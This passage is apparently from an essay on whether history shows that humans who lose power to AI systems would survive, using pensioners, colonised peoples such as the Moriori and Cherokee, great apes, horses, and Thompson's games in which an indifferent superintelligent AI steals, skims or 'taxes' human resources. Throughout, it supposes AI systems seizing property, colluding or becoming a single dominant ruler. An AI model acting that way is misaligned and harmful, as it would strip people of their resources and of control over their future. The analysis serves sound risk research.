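Some philosophers would say that people are more likely to find themselves alive if 900 lineages survived than if 100 did, so their existence is evidence for the lower risk. That principle is controversial, and an argument that depends on it is no longer a simple appeal to history. Hanson raises a related worry in the essay that Panickssery quotes, saying that people have benefited from change overall so far, "but maybe we just got lucky".

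Parts of the past are still useful as evidence, because this problem affects outcomes that leave nobody to look back. People impoverished or enslaved by their children could still have left records and descendants, so the small number of cases in history where the young enslaved the old as a group is some evidence. Researchers can also look at other lineages, or study the causes of extinction directly, as astronomers do when they estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth.

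### People born before and after 1960

Grilo's other example, people born before and after 1960, is more useful because their lives overlap. He saw no great risk to the older group, but Barnett thought that younger voters had hurt older people many times, and that cuts to medical spending could lead to early deaths.

They can both be right, because a policy can shorten thousands of lives without coming close to destroying a generation. But it is odd to ask about a generation's existential risk, since practically everyone born before 1960 will be dead by about 2080, however well the young treat them. The probability that the group dies out by then is close to 100%, so it doesn't measure how dangerous younger people are.

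It makes more sense to ask how much longer or better older generations would have lived if they had kept control. Grilo used a somewhat similar standard for AI, saying he would consider it a great risk to humans if he expected them to suffer significantly more while losing control over resources than they do in their typical lives.

That standard suits pensioners better than it suits humanity. A generation has no future beyond its members' lives for the young to take away, but humanity could continue for a very long time. If AI systems kept every living person comfortable but prevented any more births, humanity would be extinct in little more than a century, even if nobody suffered more than in a typical life.

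### What protects the old

The old are usually safe from the young, even as they lose power to them. At least five things help explain this, and the example is reassuring about AI only to the extent that those things would also hold between humans and AI systems.

**Affection.** Most young people love some old people, and parents have two decades to earn that love. Since nearly everyone has parents, people who care mainly about their own still support policies that help all old people. Hanson expects something similar with AI because firms will build AI systems to fill social roles that humans used to fill. An AI lawyer, for example, will have to talk somewhat like a human lawyer. A Bankless host objected that an unbroken chain of parents and children connects people to their ancestors, while AI starts without any such history. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* thinks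 that current models form no emotional attachments and can suddenly become the opposite of what they seem, and would want an architecture much closer to the human brain before relying on anything like raising a child. Hanson's argument makes it likely that AI systems will *behave* in familiar ways while firms are selling them to humans, but it gives much less reason to expect them to care about humans who are no longer customers.

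The same laws protect the houses of pensioners and young families. Old people also help shape these laws, since they vote, sit as judges and own much of the property. Humans in a world run by AI systems might do none of these things. Hanson puts much of his hope in law, but Carlsmith thinks he assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still restrain AI systems when they have most of the hard power. Hanson does accept that a single dominant AI would be less likely than a society of AIs to respect the property of "obsolete humans".

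**Savings.** Retired people can live without working because they own assets. Hanson thinks humans could do well in the same way if they own assets other than the AI systems themselves. But he notes that almost everyone today is in the group whose share of wealth would shrink as AI systems became more valuable, and he considers a fairly sudden transition likely enough to worry about. Savings also have to last much longer for a species than for a pensioner. Suppose human wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than total wealth, and land prices keep pace with total wealth. The amount of land humans can afford then halves about every 35 years and falls to about a thousandth after 350 years. People who owned the land itself would avoid this problem as long as others respected their title to it.

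In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud describes a future with a similar pattern. Humans without power might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps growing. The frightening phase comes later, when a basic resource such as land or energy becomes scarce and humans have to compete for it. Humanity might reach that phase, unlike a pensioner who dies after twenty comfortable years.

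Slow turnover gives older generations some protection. Young people take decades to reach positions of power, and by then many of them have mortgages and habits much like those of the people they replace. AI systems have no childhood, and their owners can copy them. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas a few hundred years ago it took about 1,000. He does not expect change to become too fast for people to adapt to. When Mowshowitz asked who these people were, Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominates the economy, which offers little reassurance to anyone else. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he accepts that a peaceful retirement for older minds is "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates. A slow transition to AI would preserve more of this protection than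 a fast one.

**Growing old.** A thirty-year-old who votes to abolish pensions may regret it at seventy. Suppose that abolition would save her an amount *s* in taxes, but cost her *b* in old age if nobody had restored pensions by then, which has probability *p*. If she is selfish and counts future money the same as present money, she will vote for it only if

*s* > *p* × *b*.

In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explains the standard result that cooperation in a repeated game breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Each old person reaches a last round and cannot repay the young afterwards. But there is always another generation, so the young can support the old, expecting that someone will later support them.

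An AI system will never become an elderly human, so for a selfish AI system *b* is zero unless mistreating humans would later harm its own interests. It might expect newer systems to overtake it, and so want a general rule against robbing those who have fallen behind. Whether that would help humans depends on whether AI systems could instead agree on a rule that protected old AI systems but not humans.

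Of the five, growing old most clearly does not apply to AI, and affection is the hardest to judge. Whether the other three apply depends on how quickly humans lose power and how many AI systems hold it.

### Are AI systems descendants?

If AI systems really were humanity's descendants, the differences might matter less, because its lineage would continue. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects that Hanson can call them descendants only because he counts culture as genes. Humans carry several separate lines of inheritance. AI systems can inherit human ideas and habits, which the post calls memes, but they will not inherit human DNA unless someone goes to considerable effort to preserve it. By this argument, people who fear replacement are not making an evolutionary mistake, because their biological lineage is competing with another one.

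This seems right as a point about evolution. A cuckoo chick carries none of the DNA of the reed warbler that raises it, so natural selection does not favour warblers that habitually raise cuckoos. An inborn tendency to favour AI systems over one's own children would not spread through DNA either, because people who had it would leave fewer children. The post also claims that Hanson's usage would count the gut bacteria a person excretes as descendants, which is less convincing because gut bacteria don't carry anyone's ideas.

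Hanson could drop the appeal to natural selection and still say that people should care about the heirs of their culture, as many teachers and writers already do. That is a reason to be pleased if AI systems carry on human culture, but it doesn't make humans any safer from them. A commenter replying to Hanson's 2012 comment points out that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus a "child" of humanity. Calling AI systems children supports no conclusion until someone shows that they resemble children in the ways that matter. For the risk to humans, the most important of these is probably that children have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents.

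Hanson also draws an analogy with a ban on leaving the Earth, proposed because people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth and might even kill them. He considers such a ban a mistake, since before anyone lives in space, nobody has a general evolutionary reason to prefer descendants who stay behind. The analogy works for a choice between two kinds of future people, but people alive now also have an interest in not being killed, whoever their descendants turn out to be. If the settlers were likely to come back and kill everyone within fifty years, a ban would be easy to defend.

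### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith reads Hanson as accusing people who worry about AI of arbitrary favouritism. These people fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people and seize property, and to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, which leaves only prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith agrees that people often treat what is merely different as dangerous, but he thinks some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes to murder people and is gaining power, fearing him more than his neighbours isn't prejudice.

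Hanson could defend the accusation by showing that AI systems will be more like humans than people worried about AI expect, or that future humans will be less like present ones. Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more argument, because training AI systems to fit into the human economy does not obviously give them human-like values in the relevant respects.

He is more interested in the second claim, and grants it for the sake of argument. If human values would drift even without AI, until people made a world that present-day humans would find worthless no matter how well they understood it, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to influence the values of future humans as well, and would still have reason to worry about AI.

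Hanson compares such influence to brainwashing. Carlsmith replies with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who only wants to make paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards another button, which will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people will value, and he thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to that unease. He also thinks AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing than the boulder case does, since training is not much like creating a mind from scratch.

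### How much of the argument survives

Hanson rightly points out that no parents have been able to guarantee their children's values forever, so the lack of such a guarantee does not by itself make AI unacceptable. The 1960 example also shows that people can lose power to their successors for decades and still live out their lives in reasonable safety, so powerlessness alone does not make ruin likely. But neither point shows that the risk from AI is low, because the old lose power to people who love some of them, depend on the same laws and will grow old themselves, and this may not be true of AI systems.

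Hanson's demand to treat both kinds of descendant alike could also make people more worried. He asks those who trust human descendants how sure they are that those descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations if culture changed much faster than it does now. Someone who isn't sure could be consistent by worrying about both kinds.

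## What happened to weaker peoples and species

Barnett compared humans in a world full of AIs to hunter-gatherers in an industrial one. Many societies have lived beside much more powerful ones, and officials, missionaries or the people themselves often counted the survivors. If one of these peoples died out, other people could still record it, which would not be true if all of humanity died out.

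Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from this history. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that strong imbalances of power between human groups have "generally turned out badly for the underdog", but they give no figures. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks people often exaggerate how much conquerors took. He argues that stronger groups have seldom seized everything, and that the cases where it made sense for them to do so often involved armies meeting peoples outside their legal system.

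People who disagree about what happened to weaker groups may partly be talking about different outcomes. A people becomes extinct when its last descendant dies. It may instead decline steeply and recover, or lose its land while its numbers hold up. Absorption is harder to see, because the descendants survive without a language or institutions of their own. Only extinction counts as a catastrophe for the group on every definition, though the other outcomes may count if they permanently ruin what the group could have become.

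The earlier figures below are estimates, and those for 1492 and 1803 are very rough.

| Group | Earlier population | Low point | Recent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 3,000 to 15,000 (1803) | 47 in the government settlement (1847), besides families elsewhere | About 30,000 people in Tasmania identify as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander (2021) |
| Moriori | About 1,700 (1835) | 101 (1862) | About 1,000 (2018) |
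| Peoples of the Americas | About 60 million (1492) | About 6 million (1600) | More than 50 million |
| Cherokee | About 16,500 in the east (1835) | Perhaps 12,500 (1839) | More than 450,000 citizens of the Cherokee Nation |

### Tasmania and the Chatham Islands

British colonists settled Tasmania in 1803. They turned hunting grounds into sheep pasture, and sealers abducted many Aboriginal women. In the Black War, from the mid-1820s to 1832, colonists killed between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people and lost more than 200 of their own. The government then moved about 200 Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of influenza and pneumonia. Historians disagree about how many Aboriginal people had died of disease before the war.

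Guive considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly served the stronger side, and says that the Tasmanians gradually died out. The second part is false. Aboriginal women had children with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and many of today's Tasmanian Aboriginal people are their descendants. The belief that the people ended with a woman called Truganini, who died in 1876, depended on counting only those without European ancestors. (The census figure in the table also includes people whose Aboriginal ancestors came from the mainland.)

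He also says that nobody could have negotiated with the Tasmanians because they had no authorities to negotiate with. But a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years persuading the remaining bands to surrender. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they did so on negotiated terms, which the government then broke.

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and had a long-standing law against killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns. The Moriori met and decided to keep their law. The newcomers killed 200 to 300 of them, enslaved the rest and forbade them to marry one another. Only 101 Moriori were left in 1862. Direct killing accounts for at most about a fifth of the fall in population. Most of the others died of disease, overwork or what Moriori elders described as despair, and few children were born.

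In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded more than 97% of the islands' land to the Māori claimants, on the ground that they had conquered it. By then both peoples lived under the same British law, which upheld the dispossession for more than a century.

The Moriori survived a 94% decline that had left about a hundred of them by 1862, and in 2021 the New Zealand parliament passed a law to settle their claims. But their survival is a poor reason for confidence. In 1862 it was reasonable to predict that they would soon be extinct, and one more epidemic might have prevented their recovery.

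### Disease and killing in the Americas

The figure of 60 million people in the Americas in 1492 comes from the geographer Alexander Koch and colleagues, who combined regional estimates in 2019. Other estimates range from 8 million to over 100 million. Scholars agree that the population collapsed, and most think that diseases from Europe and Africa, such as smallpox and measles, killed more people than violence did.

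Disease alone cannot explain the fall in population on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci thinks 200,000 to 300,000 people probably lived there in 1492. Spanish officials counted about 26,000 in 1514, four years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic. Livi-Bacci attributes much of the loss to the conquest itself. The Spanish made people mine gold, which took them away from their fields and families, so they went hungry and had fewer children.

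He contrasts Hispaniola with the Jesuit missions in and around Paraguay, where the Guaraní people kept farmland and family life and had some protection from slave raiders. Epidemics struck the missions repeatedly, but the population grew to about 140,000 in 1732. Epidemics, hunger and war then cut it by nearly half in less than a decade. The Guaraní did not control their world either, since the missions belonged to a foreign empire, but how they lived under that empire made a large difference to how well they recovered between epidemics.

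By counting killings directly, the historian Benjamin Madley estimated that settlers, militias and soldiers killed about 9,500 to 16,000 Native people in California from 1846 to 1873. The Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 over roughly the same years, so the killings account for about a tenth of the decline. That fraction understates the settlers' part in it, because militias also drove people from their land, which made them more likely to starve or fall ill.

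The split between disease and killing affects what one can infer from the Americas. If germs did most of the damage, even a well-meaning stronger party might have destroyed much of the population, so the death toll is weaker evidence of how often the strong *choose* to destroy the weak. The Spanish Crown lost taxpayers and workers in the collapse, which it did not want. But the death toll can still be evidence of the risk to weaker groups, since the people who died were no better off for the lack of a plan to kill them.

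Contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon continued into the twentieth century, so the records are better. The anthropologist Robert Walker and colleagues compiled records of 117 epidemics that struck 59 Indigenous societies in and around the Amazon between 1875 and 2008. These epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the deaths. Death rates fell with time after peaceful contact. The anthropologist Marcus Hamilton and colleagues examined censuses of 238 surviving Indigenous populations in Brazil. All had lost many people around the time of contact, but most were growing again within ten years.

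The word "surviving" matters a lot. The Brazilian anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro had compared lists from 1900 and 1957. Of the 230 Indigenous groups on the earlier list, 87 had disappeared by the later date. This is 38% in 57 years. If the annual probability of disappearing was a constant *h*, then

(1 − *h*)^57 = 143/230,

which makes *h* about 0.8% a year. Some of the 87 groups had merged with others or with the surrounding population, so this is not purely a rate of extinction. It is still far worse than anyone would guess from the 238 populations that Hamilton and colleagues could study.

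### The Cherokee and the Indian princes

By the 1820s the Cherokee, a people of the south-eastern United States, had a written constitution, courts, a newspaper and treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. Even so, in 1838 the army began to force about 16,000 Cherokees off their land and west to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, around 4,000 died in camps or on the way.

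Guive sees this as a departure from an earlier policy. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native peoples to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and settlers could have the rest. Guive says the policy was working well for the Cherokee until President Andrew Jackson abandoned it, partly from racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers out. He thinks the decision also hurt the United States, because other tribes learned not to trust its offers and the later wars cost more.

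That may be a good argument that the removal was irrational, but the Cherokee still lost their homeland, even though the stronger side had better options. Jefferson's policy also involved taking most of their land, though more slowly and with fewer deaths. In 2021, the sociologist Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated that Native nations in the contiguous United States had lost about 99% of their historical land. Many of the people survived, but "total expropriation" is a reasonable description of that loss.

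Under British rule in India, by contrast, the rulers of princely states ran local affairs while Britain controlled the states' defence and foreign relations. More than 500 of these states remained when British rule ended in 1947, covering about two fifths of the land and holding about a quarter of the people. Guive points to the royal houses that kept their lands until 1948 as evidence that conquerors often leave property alone.

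The princes were less secure than this suggests. In the 1840s and 1850s the British governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and took the large kingdom of Awadh on the grounds that its ruler governed badly. After the rebellion of 1857, Britain promised to stop annexing states because it had found loyal princes useful. So the princes' safety depended partly on a change in British policy, which they could influence only by making themselves useful or dangerous.

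The fate of the princes is also weak evidence about what happened to ordinary Indians. India's population grew from about 250 million in 1881 to nearly 390 million in 1941, so British rule did not cause a population collapse like the one in the Americas. But Indians had little say over how the government responded to famine, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. Although India was powerless for much of this period, it was never close to extinction. Its people were still exposed to disasters that a government answerable to them would have had stronger reasons to prevent.

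### Excluded groups since 1945

To measure how often weaker groups suffer mass killing, researchers can list many groups, record how much power each has every year, and count how many suffer it. This method is better than relying on famous cases, which do not show how often mass killing happens. Several datasets make part of the method possible.

The Ethnic Power Relations dataset covers ethnic groups that a political organisation claims to represent at the national level, or whose members the state systematically keeps out of some part of public politics. For each year, researchers judge how much influence a group's representatives have on the national executive, roughly the cabinet, the presidency and the army leadership. Some groups rule alone or nearly alone. Others share power as senior or junior partners, depending on the number and importance of the positions they hold.

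The remaining groups are mostly excluded. In the dataset, an excluded group is "powerless" if its representatives have no influence at the national level but the state does not explicitly discriminate against it, and "discriminated" if the state actively keeps its members out of power. Exclusion in this sense is milder than the powerlessness the Moriori suffered. Members of a "powerless" group, for example, may vote, own businesses and run their own villages.

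*Introducing the Ethnic One-Sided Violence dataset* (Fjelde, Hultman et al., 2021) describes a related dataset, which identifies the ethnic groups of civilians whom governments and other armed groups deliberately killed from 1989 to 2013. The dataset starts from 795 cases in which one perpetrator killed at least 25 civilians in one year. Researchers normally list a victim group only if a source explicitly names it, but they can list a group after a single death (Schubiger and Fjelde, 2019, *The Ethnic One-Sided Violence Dataset Codebook*). They then judge separately whether the killers chose victims by ethnicity, which requires evidence that at least half of the group's dead were killed in incidents where victims were chosen this way.

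The dataset does not include deaths for each ethnic group, because Schubiger and Fjelde considered the information too uneven to publish. A group that lost one member can therefore look the same as a group that lost ten thousand. The dataset is useful for finding out whom armed forces target, but much less useful for estimating how close a group came to destruction.

*Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) provides better counts of large killings. It records 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which an organised armed force deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a year because of their ethnic, political or religious group, in order to destroy the group or make it fear for its survival. Of these, 85 met the paper's suggested threshold for genocide or "politicide", the equivalent for political groups. That threshold requires at least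 1,000 deaths and evidence that the killers had announced or organised a plan against the group.

This is about 1.2 episodes a year. To turn it into a risk for each group, one needs the number of groups. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues (2019), in *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War*, used 14,522 group-years, where one group observed for one year counts as one group-year. They left out groups that ruled alone or dominated the government. Over 24 or 25 years this comes to about 600 groups at a time. If each episode struck one of these groups, the risk was

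1.2 / 600 = 0.2% per group per year.

The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2022-23* (2022) suggests a similar figure. It reports that one or two countries a year suffer a new mass killing, in which armed forces deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. Spread over 600 groups, this is an annual risk of about 0.17% to 0.33% per group.

The estimate is crude. Some victims were political groups, which are not on the list of ethnic groups, and some episodes struck several groups. There were also fewer independent countries in 1950, so fewer groups to count. The true figure could easily be half or double this one.

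Neither count separates groups that shared power from those that did not, so comparing them takes an assumption. Suppose half the groups were excluded and the killers were *k* times as likely to target them in any given year. If the average risk is 0.2%, then the risk for a group that shared power was

0.2% / (0.5 + 0.5*k*),

and the risk for an excluded group was *k* times that.

| How much likelier for excluded groups | Yearly risk, sharing power | Yearly risk, excluded |
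|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 3 times | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10 times | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| Killers target only excluded groups | 0% | 0.40% |

Exclusion could therefore multiply a group's yearly risk many times and still leave it below 0.5%. But a yearly risk of 0.4% adds up to about 33% over a century if it stays constant and each year is independent. The share of groups that ever suffer such a killing would be lower, because killers often return to the same groups.

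Some evidence suggests that the ratio is well above one. A project summary by the Swiss Network for International Studies describes ethnic exclusion as the main driver of ethnic targeting by states in civil wars, but cautions that the researchers have not fully disentangled exclusion, political demands and killing. The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2024-25* includes the percentage of a population that faces discrimination among its many variables.

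The killing also seems to depend on whether the government feels threatened. Butcher and colleagues found that genocide or politicide was more likely to begin in countries with civil war, war with another state or successful coups, and less likely in richer countries. Uzoyi and Demir suggest a reason in replication data for a study of excluded ethnic groups. A rebellion by one group encourages others, so a government that has excluded several has more to worry about when one rebels.

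If so, many victims since 1945 were powerless in that they had no share in government, but they weren't harmless. This resembles Bales's "Goldilocks zone", in which a group is weak enough to control but still dangerous enough to be worth controlling. Violence can also create the danger it was meant to remove. Cederman and colleagues found that when a state had targeted a group's civilians in peacetime, armed organisations linked to that group were more likely to start a civil war the next year. A group with no ability to resist might escape this cycle, though the Moriori did not.

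Mass killing is also much more common than extinction. According to Butcher and colleagues, destroying a whole ethnic or political group "appears to be exceedingly difficult", and even the Nazis failed to do so. They add in a footnote that empires and settler societies may have destroyed groups more often in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and mention Indigenous peoples in Brazil and Russia and the Yana of northern California. Their data begin in 1946, so extinction could have been much more common before then, even if it has been very rare in recent decades.

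### Great apes and American horses

The difference in power between humans and other animals is larger than that between any two human societies. No species of great ape has become extinct in modern times, but the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists all of them as endangered or critically endangered. The ecologist Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that Borneo lost almost 150,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015 through hunting and deforestation. But mountain gorillas increased from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 in 2018. Rangers and vets protect them, and tourists pay a lot to see them.

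Neither orangutans nor gorillas had any say in what happened to them. Orangutans suffered mostly because people wanted their forest for timber and farmland, or killed them for meat and to protect crops. Gorillas recovered because enough people decided to protect them. A powerless species can do well if someone stronger protects it, but it can also lose most of its numbers to people who have nothing against it.

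American horses did very well under human control while people needed them to pull ploughs and wagons. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors and motor vehicles then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained. Farmers sold many of the old animals for slaughter and stopped breeding new ones. The number of horses has since risen to around 7 million, mostly because people like riding them.

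The horse population thus fell by almost 90% without a war or any wish to get rid of horses. The species was never near extinction, and an average riding horse may well live better than a horse that hauled coal. Unlike conquered peoples such as the Moriori, horses had become numerous because humans chose to breed them, so the fall partly reversed a rise that humans had caused.

### How far a common legal order protected the weak

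Based on this sort of history, Guive guesses that AI systems are more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. If different AI systems gradually join organisations that also contain humans, he expects something closer to the present economy, in which Amazon and a man selling ice cream on the beach respect each other's property. He reasons that seizing one group's property makes everyone else's less secure.

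Sudden contact was dangerous. Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Taíno people of Hispaniola and many Amazonian groups suffered terribly within a few decades of meeting outsiders. It is harder to tell how much the lack of common laws contributed, because these peoples also lacked immunity to the outsiders' diseases. Two societies that met suddenly without exchanging germs might have fared much better.

The Cherokee's history counts against Guive's view. They had known Europeans for generations, traded and signed treaties with them, and used their courts. Those ties seem to have delayed the loss of their land, but did not stop it once settlers wanted the land badly enough and the president sided with them. The Moriori lost most of their land in a court that applied the same law to everyone on the islands.

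People have also attacked groups with whom they had shared a legal order for much longer. Germany's Jews had been citizens with equal rights since 1871. The Nazi government used new laws to take away their citizenship and much of their property, then murdered about six million Jews, roughly two thirds of those in Europe. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed at least half a million Tutsi, probably three quarters of those in the country. The killers and their victims had often lived in the same villages.

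Guive discusses the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, and says that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from the need to make threats credible. He doesn't think irrational ideology fits the usual worry about AI. This is a fair defence of his claim about when expropriation is rational, but it is less useful for estimating how often weaker groups come to harm, because that estimate has to include harm done for irrational reasons.

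Bengio and colleagues rely more on comparisons with other species. They note that a predator would usually harm itself by hunting its prey to extinction, but that invasive species can push native ones into a smaller role or eliminate them. They think the comparison with invasive species fits AI better, because companies design AI systems to do what humans do. Human activity is also unintentionally driving many species extinct.

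Invasive species caused many of the best-documented extinctions by eating native animals or making them ill. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam. Ecologists have found far fewer cases in which a newcomer eliminated a native species only by competing with it for food or space. If AI systems only competed with humans for work, this comparison would therefore suggest human decline rather than extinction. The unintended destruction of habitats is a more worrying precedent, because a species cannot adapt to a smaller role if it has nowhere left to live.

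Bengio and colleagues are right that many of the best-known cases "turned out badly", if that means that weaker groups often lost land, freedom or much of their population. The cases do not support the much stronger claim that such groups usually died out. Guive is right that conquerors often left weaker groups something, but what they left ranged from an Indian prince's palace to a reservation on land that settlers did not want.

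### Which cases to count

The base rate of disappearance among groups that lack control over their world, meaning how often such groups have disappeared in the past, depends heavily on which groups are counted. About 38% of the Indigenous groups on Ribeiro's list disappeared in 57 years. Among the ethnic groups in national politics since 1946, total destruction has been extremely rare. None of the great apes has died out, but all of them are endangered.

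The evidence also depends on what counts as one case. The Americas after 1492 could be a single case, in which the Indigenous population fell by 90% but survived, or hundreds of cases, one for each people, with many extinctions. The hundreds of cases are much weaker evidence than they appear, because the same epidemics and empires struck many of these peoples, so their fates were not independent. Similarly, Ribeiro's 87 lost groups faced one expanding frontier in one country, so their number is weak evidence of how often other frontiers would have had the same effect.

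The rate also changed over time. If Ribeiro's 0.8% a year had continued for a century, more than half of the groups would have disappeared. Instead, most of the surviving populations in Brazil began to grow, as vaccines reached them and the state started to protect some of their land. Someone who used the recent rate to predict the following decades would have been far too optimistic in 1900 and far too pessimistic in 1957.

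It therefore makes sense to choose a reference class by the features that seem to cause the harm. One is what the stronger party wants. Settlers in Tasmania wanted pasture, and the people already living there were an obstacle, whereas the British in India wanted revenue and trade, for which they needed Indians alive and working. Another is whether anyone powerful takes the weaker side, as the gorillas' protectors did. But each added feature leaves fewer cases, and a person who already expects a good or bad outcome can usually find features that support it. It would be more honest to give the rates for several classes and state which resemblances one is relying on. This would still leave open how much weight the rates deserve in an estimate of the risk from AI.

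### Peoples whom nobody recorded

A group that left no trace can't be counted. In August 2022 a man died in the Tanaru territory in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. He had lived alone for about 26 years after ranchers and other attackers killed the rest of his people, probably between the 1970s and the 1990s. Nobody knows what they called themselves or what language they spoke. Officials learned of them only because he outlived the others and someone noticed his huts and gardens.

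Suppose a fraction *d* of all weaker groups perished. Historians know of a fraction *a* of the groups that perished and a fraction *b* of those that survived. The share of *known* groups that perished is then

*d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*).

If 40 out of 100 groups perished, and historians know of all 60 survivors but only 10 of the groups that perished, the apparent rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. There would be no bias if historians were equally likely to know of surviving and perished groups, however many groups were missing.

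This problem is acute in the modern datasets. Ethnic Power Relations begins in 1946 and includes only groups with some role in national politics, so a people that settlers had destroyed by 1900 cannot appear in it. It also leaves out very small groups that no organisation claims to represent and that the state has barely noticed, though a single massacre or epidemic could most easily wipe out such groups. Censuses that start at first contact miss other groups, because diseases sometimes arrived before the census-takers.

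Other biases can make weaker groups look more endangered than they are. Historians write more about massacres than about small peoples who lived quietly beside large ones for centuries. An older dataset, Minorities at Risk, mostly covers minorities that researchers already considered at risk. Some groups vanished from the records because their members married neighbours, changed languages and stopped using the old name, and officials who could no longer find them may have recorded them as extinct. Aboriginal Tasmanians were recorded as extinct while their descendants were still living on the islands of Bass Strait.

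## Why a stronger group may spare a weaker one

A stronger group can have selfish reasons to leave a weaker one alive. When Britain ruled India, it needed Indians alive to farm, trade and pay taxes, whether or not its officials cared about them. Someone who thinks AI systems would have such reasons can accept that these systems will run the world and care nothing for humans, and still doubt that they will destroy humanity. Several writers have tried to work out when self-interest would be enough to keep a stronger group from destroying a weaker one.

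The most detailed attempt, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), uses a series of simple games. In them, a superintelligent AI gives human welfare no weight and wants to acquire resources. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with humans who can punish theft and then removes their protections one at a time.

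### Humans who can punish theft

In the first game, the AI system moves first. If it steals and humans do nothing, it gets its best payoff, *S*. If it trades, it gets *E*. If it steals and humans respond, they take back the zinc and punish it, for example by fining it or capping its electricity, which leaves it with −*P*. The ordering is

*S* > *E* > −*P*.

The AI system would therefore like to steal if it could get away with it, but it prefers trade to theft followed by punishment.

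Humans won't always respond to a theft. Suppose they lose *H* from a theft and would lose *C* by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI system. They respond only if *C* < *H*. The AI system can predict this, so it trades if *C* < *H* and steals otherwise. If humans lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by responding, their threat to respond is credible. If they would lose 15 by responding, they put up with the theft, much as societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

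People in this position can reliably influence what the AI system does, so they are not powerless. The game shows that an indifferent AI system may treat people well if they can hurt it, which few people who worry about powerlessness would deny.

### Humans who can only leave

Thompson next assumes that the AI system is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AI systems control other territories. Humans can now respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The game repeats forever, and the local AI system can also skim, taking only part of the zinc so that people stay.

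If it takes everything, it gets *S* once and a smaller amount, *s*, in every later period, because some of the producers have left. If it skims, it gets *T* every period. It never trades, because even *s* is worth more to it than *E*. How it chooses between skimming and taking everything depends on its patience. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit now, so that δ = 0.9 means it discounts the next period by 10%. It skims if

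*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra zinc it gets now by taking everything. The left-hand side is the later drop in what it can take, discounted by one period. A patient AI system therefore does not take everything. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which rulers compete for subjects by robbing them less.

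This works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, perhaps because it needs little zinc or is kinder. If every ruler took everything, people would gain nothing by moving, and no ruler would fear it. People also flee only after the first theft, so it must leave them alive and able to travel. If an AI system took their food rather than their zinc, they might all starve before they could leave.

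### Humans with one ruler

The AI systems might also collude, or one of them might become much stronger than the rest. In either case, humans have no moves. This is the first of the games in which they are completely powerless, so it is the most relevant to whether powerlessness implies a high existential risk.

Thompson's answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why rulers restrain themselves. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but a bandit who settles there and robs the same people every year does better if he leaves them enough to plant the next crop. A dominant AI system would also have a lasting interest in human output. If it takes everything, people have less reason or ability to produce, and its later takings fall to *s*. If it "taxes" them instead, it gets *T* every period. The condition for restraint is the same as before, but output now falls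 because people give up rather than leave.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose humans produce 100 units a year as long as the AI system leaves them half, but never produce anything again once it has taken everything. Taking everything once is worth 100. Taking half every year is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

Partial theft is worth more than total theft, which yields 100, whenever δ is above 0.5. At δ = 0.9, partial theft is worth 500, five times as much as total theft. At δ = 0.4 it is worth about 83, so the AI system takes everything. If humans would still produce 20 units a year after losing everything, total theft becomes more attractive, and the AI system holds back only if δ is at least 0.625.

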